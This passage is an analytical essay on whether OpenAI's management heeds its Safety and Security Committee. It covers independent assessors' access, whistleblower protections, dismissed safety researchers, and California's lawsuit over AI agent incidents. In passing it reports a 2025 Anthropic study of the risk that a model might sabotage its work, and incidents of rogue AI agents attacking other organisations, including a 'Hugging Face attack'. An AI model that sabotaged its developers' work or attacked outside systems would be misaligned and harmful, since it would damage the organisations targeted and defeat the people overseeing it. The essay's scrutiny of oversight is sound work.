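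Mother Jones is right that an investigation isn't truly independent if its subject approves the investigators and chooses whom they can interview. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. thezvi's judgement seems fairer overall. He welcomed the four choices as credible and useful, but argued that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. The most promising part is a follow-up that Transluce plans for early 2027, which would include information about how test results affect release decisions. That information would come close to showing an assessor whether the company heeds the committee.

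Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's critics now hold OpenAI to that standard. Before that, in 2025, Anthropic had published a report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage its work, together with reviews by METR and by an internal team that challenges the company's safety arguments. METR accepted the main conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The internal team's role is somewhat like internal audit, though it examines arguments about models rather than compliance with decisions.

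For Anthropic's committees, too, wider access would help only if it covered the right records. An evaluator with an employee's access might read every test result and still not see what the Long-Term Benefit Trust had asked the directors to do, because ordinary employees don't see that. The agreement at both companies would have to explicitly include board minutes.

### Staff as witnesses and backers

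The engineers who prepared a launch are the people most likely to know if the company ignored its safety committee. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for protection for employees who speak out, including an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

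Since 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and to pass those reports to directors at least once a quarter. But a product engineer may not count as safety staff under the statute. State law also protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct, but ignoring the SSC may not be illegal, since it might only breach a contract that the engineer has never seen.

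David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, then left. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he wrote in a letter in *The Atlantic* that the company's "culture is broken" and that its reliance on trial and error guarantees periodic failures. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

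Robinson was well placed to notice if management had overridden the committee on a launch. The complaints reported from his letter are about speed and overconfidence, not ignored rulings. This is slight evidence that open defiance of the committee hasn't been OpenAI's main problem. However, he may have had legal reasons to leave things out, and if the committee seldom objected, management would have had few objections to override.

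OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, which may make such witnesses scarcer. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators.

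The researchers present the dismissals as part of a retreat from openness. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

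An outsider can't judge who is right about the dismissals. A company may legitimately punish employees who give away secrets, and a researcher may sincerely believe that sharing information was part of the job. Either way, colleagues who work with assessors have learned that misjudging what to share could end their careers.

Even a small change in their willingness to talk could matter. In the earlier illustration, an order known to 100 people had a 63 per cent chance of leaking, and management gained from defying it only if that chance was below 40 per cent. If the dismissals halved each person's chance of talking, the chance of a leak would fall to 39 per cent, and management would have a reason to defy the order.

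Staff can also back a committee by refusing to work on a launch that it has blocked. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they can force the board to change course if nearly all of them act together. They have not yet done anything comparable in support of the SSC, and they could hardly do so while its rulings remain secret. The three researchers took their complaint to the committee after losing their jobs. A published answer would give their former colleagues some idea of whether the committee was worth supporting.

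### What a court could force into the open

The public learned about the two formal delays only because Musk sued OpenAI over a different matter. Other lawsuits may reveal more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its foundation on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he claims that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 known incidents.

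Bonta based the suit on consumer protection and public nuisance law, not on the memorandum that protects the SSC's powers, but the committee's conduct could still become important. If its members warned management about the tests, Bonta would have a strong argument that OpenAI knew of the danger. If nobody told them about the tests, he could argue that OpenAI's oversight was weaker than the public had been led to think. He could demand the committee's records in either case, though OpenAI might fight to keep them confidential.

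Subpoenas have produced little so far. Bonta's complaint describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with his office. No court has tested these claims. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) drew up a subpoena covering related events in July as well as the break-in.

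Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that outsiders have often learned about dangerous incidents at AI companies weeks or months late, and sometimes only because independent researchers found them first. Those incidents left traces on other organisations' computers, but a launch against a committee's private order would not, so it would probably be even harder to discover.

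### Disclosures that would settle the question

Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to explain in its annual report when and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed a model, and what it knew about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. It also asks for the contract's definition of "safety and security", the board resolution setting out the committee's authority, and specific figures for its budget and staff. With this information, outsiders could tell what the committee has the authority to decide and whether it has the means to do so.

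They would also need a register of disputes to find out whether management obeys the committee. For each major model, the register could give the date management proposed to go ahead, the SAG's advice, the committee's decision, and the date and form of the eventual launch. It should include cases the committee considered and let pass, because those are the eight missing disputes in the illustration. The committee could leave out technical details that would help an attacker and publish each entry a few months after the decision. An auditor chosen by the foundation could then compare the register with the company's computer records.

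Two dates would help show whether the committee delayed GPT-6.1 Astra: when it first asked for the model to wait, if it ever did, and when management gave up the October release. If the committee asked while managers still wanted to launch, OpenAI could point to an expensive ruling it had obeyed. If management had already decided to wait, the public would still have no example of the committee stopping a launch the company was determined to make.
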